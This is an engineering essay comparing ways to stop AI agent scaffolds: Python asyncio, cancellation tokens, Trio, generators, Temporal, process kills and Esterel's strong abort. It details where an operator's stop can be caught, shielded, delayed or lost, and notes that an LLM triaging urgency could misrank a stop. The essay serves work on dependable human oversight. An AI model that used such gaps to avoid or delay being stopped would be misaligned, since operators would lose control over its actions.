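The gate that blocks every tool call after a stop needs only one bit of memory, and a programmer could write it in Python as easily as in Lustre. Ordinary languages, workflow software and operating systems can also stop a computation. The case for a synchronous language depends on how these mechanisms differ from abort: whether the running code can prevent the stop, how fast the stop acts, whether it can end one sub-agent without ending the others, and what happens if a result arrives at the same moment as the stop.

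### Exceptions and tokens

Python's asyncio library runs one task at a time and switches only when the current task waits for something. Its `cancel()` method arranges for an exception to appear inside the task. According to Python's documentation, the task can suppress this exception, so the method doesn't guarantee cancellation. The documentation discourages suppression, but a programmer can cause it by accident:

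```
while True:
    try:
        reply = await call_model(history)
        break
    except:
        await asyncio.sleep(1)
```

This loop is meant to retry after a network error, but an `except` that names no exception catches all of them, including the cancellation. If the operator presses stop during the model call, the agent waits a second and calls the model again. A time limit has the same weakness, because `wait_for` cancels a task when its time runs out but then waits for the task to end. Here it would wait for the second model call too.

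If a reply and a stop arrive together, the result depends on which one asyncio handles first. If asyncio resumes the agent with the reply first, the agent may start a tool before the exception reaches it.

C# and Go use cancellation tokens, objects that a program passes to every function that may have to stop. *Timeouts and cancellation for humans* (Smith, 2018) explains why tokens are safer than an exception that is raised only once. Suppose a program stops sending a message because the connection is dead, and its clean-up code then tries to send a closing message over the same connection. With the exception, the program hangs again because nothing interrupts the second attempt. A token stays cancelled, so the closing message fails at once.

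But a token works only if every function passes it on and checks it. When Smith was writing, C#'s high-level networking functions accepted a token but ignored it. Go's function for opening a connection needed 40 lines of code to support cancellation, and the first version had a timing bug that wasn't discovered for a year. A post in the forum thread *Structured concurrency in Rust* makes the general point that a routine is safe to cancel only if every routine it uses is. If a scaffold relies on 50 libraries and each has an independent 99% chance of handling cancellation correctly, the chance that all of them do is about 61%.

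### Structured concurrency

Structured concurrency requires every task to end before the block of code that started it does. The term seems to come from Martin Sústrik, according to *About the Structured concurrency category*, a page on Trio's forum. In Trio, a program can start a task only inside a block called a nursery, which stays open until all its tasks have ended. A sub-agent therefore can't keep running after the agent that started it has ended, unless that agent started it in a nursery passed in from outside. Trio also has cancel scopes, which are blocks that the program can cancel as a whole, including any nurseries inside them.

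This is very close to nested aborts. *Structured Synchronous Programming* (Sant'Anna, 2015) describes Céu as an extension of structured programming in which several lines of execution can wait at the same time and keep their state between reactions. Céu's `par/or` statement ends all its branches as soon as one of them finishes. In the ABRO example, it serves the same purpose as Esterel's abort. A Trio program can copy this by running the agent and a task that waits for the stop button in one nursery, then cancelling the scope when either finishes.

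Berry (1993) argues in *Preemption in concurrent systems* that handling preemption accurately requires a model that includes time. Trio has no notion of two events in the same instant, so its rules don't give a stop priority over a reply that arrives with it. A cancellation also takes effect only when the task next waits. According to the documentation of flake8-async, a Python code checker, Trio's own functions are guaranteed to check for cancellation, but asyncio's are not.

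Trio would end the faulty retry loop above because the cancellation stays in force, so the call to `sleep`, which is outside the `try` block, raises it again. But code inside a cancel scope can still deliberately block cancellation by opening an inner scope and setting `shield = True`. Smith tells ordinary users to forget this option exists. The body of a strong abort has no way to block the abort.

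Python has since added task groups, which work like nurseries. They need a special rule for when a task in the group fails just as outside code cancels the group. The group then cancels its parent task a second time so that the outside cancellation is not lost. Python 3.13 improved how task groups handle such coincidences. Esterel's weak abort can lose a stop in a similar way, while a strong abort avoids the problem without an extra rule.

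### A stop that ordinary code cannot refuse

An ordinary programming language can provide a stop that the running code can't catch. *Handling user input with structured concurrency* (Dubroy, 2022) describes two versions of Abro, a small JavaScript library. In the first, cancellation raised an exception, which the user's code could catch and then continue running. The second used generators, which are functions that pause themselves and continue only when other code resumes them. The library cancels a generator by discarding it.

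A scaffold could apply this to a whole agent:

```
while True:
    events = all_events_since_last_time()
    if STOP in events:
        break
    agent.resume(events)
```

Once STOP is among the events, the loop never resumes the agent, whatever the agent's code contains. This rule, called strong abort, also means that the agent never receives a reply that arrives with STOP.

The language doesn't check the rest. If `resume` never returns, the loop never handles the stop, and if the agent's code starts tools directly instead of returning requests, those tools keep running after that code is stopped. In Python, discarding a paused generator also raises an exception inside it, so its clean-up code can still run.

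For a single stop button, these five lines provide most of what Esterel's abort would. If the scaffold also needs holds, budgets and a time-limited clean-up, the programmer has to write the priorities between them by hand. The scaffold would then gradually become a synchronous runtime without the compiler's checks.

### Workflow engines

A workflow engine logs a program's steps so that the program can resume after a crash. Temporal's *AI Agent Reference Architecture* puts the agent's loop into a deterministic workflow and each model call or tool call into an activity, which runs outside the workflow. This division resembles the one between a synchronous program and its external tasks. After a crash, the engine reruns the workflow's code and supplies the recorded results instead of repeating finished calls.

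Temporal's guide to cancellation describes two ways to stop a workflow. Cancellation lets the workflow's code clean up first, but the code can also catch the error and ignore the cancellation, according to an answer in the forum thread *Workflow Cancellation vs Terminate*. Termination gives the code no chance to react. It takes effect on Temporal's server, which doesn't notify the machines running the activities, so activities already in progress continue, as an answer in *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?* explains. Activities that haven't started never will, so termination provides a narrow guarantee that the agent starts no new actions.

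Cancellation can be slow. An activity can receive a cancellation only when it sends a heartbeat, a periodic message that it is still working, and Temporal warns that activities without heartbeats can't be cancelled this way. Users in the forum thread *Problems cancelling a running activity from parent workflow* found that cancellation could take up to 80% of the heartbeat timeout, which is 24 seconds with the 30-second timeout in Temporal's example for streamed replies. The same page's example for ordinary replies sends one heartbeat before the model call and none during it, so the activity can't receive a cancellation during the call.

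The reference design also has a signal for ending a session, but the loop checks it only between user messages. One message can lead to 20 rounds of model and tool calls, and the agent could continue through all of them after an operator mistook this signal for a stop button.

Temporal offers a stronger guarantee when a stop and a result coincide, because its log puts them in a fixed order that a replay reproduces. When a workflow cancels a running activity, a setting determines whether the workflow waits for the activity's outcome or continues without it, according to *When a Workflow is cancelled, how is the ongoing execution handled?*. An activity that exceeds its time limit keeps running, but the server rejects its late result, according to a post in *Activity don’t have retry and task is failed inside heartbeat period*. With Esterel's `exec`, the programmer has to write the code that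 drops old replies.

### Killing the process

A Unix program can catch the signal that Ctrl-C sends, but not SIGKILL, which makes the operating system end the process without running any more of its code. It also can't catch SIGSTOP, which freezes the process. Killing a process doesn't kill the processes it started, so Linux can place a process and its descendants in a control group and kill them together. Stopping a container has the same effect.

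A kill usually takes milliseconds, but a process waiting for a faulty disk may not end until the wait is over. Container tools often signal a program to exit before killing it. By default, `docker stop` gives the program 10 seconds.

Being able to kill a scaffold is a strong argument against adopting a new language, because a kill works on any scaffold, however badly written. It needs only a working operating system, which a synchronous scaffold also needs, and doesn't depend on instants that end, a correct compiler or fast host functions. It also ends background processes that the scaffold has no record of. A kill is sudden, but a scaffold has to survive power failures anyway, and a kill creates few situations that a power failure doesn't.

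The case for killing the whole process is weaker when the operator wants to stop only part of the work. *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding-agent engine in which one process can serve individual developers and a chat bot for a team of 50, so killing that process to stop one agent would end everyone's work. The engine also avoids forced kills because they can leave stray files or damaged state.

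Running each sub-agent in its own process lets the operator kill just one. But that sub-agent may have been holding a lock or writing a file, and its parent may be waiting for a summary that will never come. The scaffold still needs code to detect that the sub-agent has died, release the lock and inform the parent. Nested aborts and finalizers help to organise this code.

A kill also doesn't determine what happens to a result that arrives at the same time. Suppose the model's reply contains a call to send an email, and the operator kills the process in the same millisecond. The email may or may not go out, and if the process dies before it writes to its log, there is no record of which happened. This is harmless for a database that undoes unfinished transactions when the connection closes, but an email server has no such mechanism. Work that the scaffold started on other computers may also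 continue, because a killed scaffold can't send the signals to stop it.

### How agent runtimes stop in 2026

In Sema Code, the main agent and its sub-agents share one abort controller, JavaScript's version of a cancellation token. The engine handles an interruption at four points:

- After the model has replied and before any tool starts, it records every requested operation as cancelled.
- Just before each tool, it checks again and skips the tool.
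- While a tool is running, it distinguishes a user's refusal, which stays in the conversation history, from an ordinary stop.
- After the tools have finished, it discards unfinished results and doesn't call the model again.

One signal stops the whole tree of agents, but it can't stop just one sub-agent because they all share the controller. The four checks cover the moments when an agent could start something new, but the programmers had to find those moments themselves. With a strong abort, they would write the stop condition once.

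*Agentao*, by Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), lets a user cancel more selectively, by stopping a turn, a tool call or a background sub-agent. The runtime passes a cancellation token to every tool that supports one and logs a final event for each call, so every call that starts in the log also ends there. If a tool doesn't support cancellation, the runtime has to either wait for it to finish or log an end it can't confirm. After a call is cancelled, the model also receives an instruction not to attempt the same action by other means. Jin and colleagues state that the system has no formal safety guarantee, and they didn't measure its performance.

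Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026), in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, measured delays. Their system at the software company SAP assigns business events to specialist agents and can set a task aside when something more urgent arrives. They tested it in a simulation with two kinds of orchestrator, one that plans all calls in advance and one that decides step by step. The table shows the average wait for urgent events.

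| Orchestrator | Number of agents | Without preemption | With preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Under 10 | 21 s | 15 s |
| Step by step | 20 to 80 | 79 s | 68 s |
| Step by step | 200 | 107 s | 56 s |
| Planned | Under 10 | 108 s | 42 s |
| Planned | 20 to 80 | 323 s | 81 s |
| Planned | 200 | 305 s | 79 s |

Preemption helped in every case, but the waits were still long for an emergency, partly because the system can switch tasks only between calls to agents. Real agents would probably make the waits longer, since the simulated ones answered after a single model call. Dhanyamraju and colleagues list preemption during a call as an open problem. An abort around `exec` would solve the problem on the scaffold's side, but the called agent might keep working.

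A language model also decides how urgent each event is. An operator's stop should bypass this step, because the model could misjudge how urgent the stop is and leave it in the queue.

### What a synchronous language would cost

Few programmers know these languages. Sant'Anna wrote in 2015 that the structured synchronous style had remained confined to real-time embedded control, while other reactive styles had spread further. This makes hiring harder, and it is also a safety problem because a stop button's code gets little review if only one person on the team can read it. HipHop.js is easier for JavaScript teams to adopt, but they would still have to learn its rules for time and causality.

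Esterel's fixed program structure is another disadvantage, since Trio and Temporal can start a new task whenever a model's output calls for one. Most of a scaffold would also still be written outside Esterel. The earlier program with two sub-agents has about 30 lines of Esterel, and the compiler's guarantees don't cover the ordinary code that builds prompts, reads replies and runs tools.

A team can limit these drawbacks by writing only a small supervisor in a synchronous language. The agents stay in Python, each in its own container, and the supervisor's kill handler kills that agent's container. The supervisor determines what stops and in what order, and the operating system enforces the stop on local processes.

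A team that needs only a stop button doesn't need a supervisor written in a synchronous language, because a one-bit gate and a container kill are enough. The language becomes more useful as stops, holds, budgets and leases begin to interact, because the number of possible combinations of simultaneous events grows faster than a team can test them. It is still unknown how many faults such a supervisor would prevent in practice.

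### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | What can refuse the stop | When it takes effect | Can it stop one part? | Stop and result together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception (asyncio) | Any code that catches it | When the task next runs | Yes, one task | Depends on which the event loop handles first |
| Cancellation token | Any function that doesn't check it | At the next check | Yes, whatever holds the token | Depends on when the code checks |
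| Structured concurrency (Trio) | Code that shields itself | At the next wait | Yes, one scope with everything in it | No fixed priority |
| Discarded generator | Nothing, if all actions go through the loop | When the agent next pauses | Yes, one generator | The loop's author decides |
| Temporal cancellation | Workflow or activity code | After the next heartbeat for activities | Yes, one activity | The log fixes the order |
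| Temporal termination | Running activities continue | At once for new activities | Yes, one workflow | The log fixes the order |
| Operating-system kill | Nothing inside without control of the host | Usually within milliseconds | Yes, one process or container, without clean-up | Undetermined |
| Strong abort (Esterel) | Nothing in the body, but external tasks may continue | In the next instant | Yes, any statement | The stop wins |
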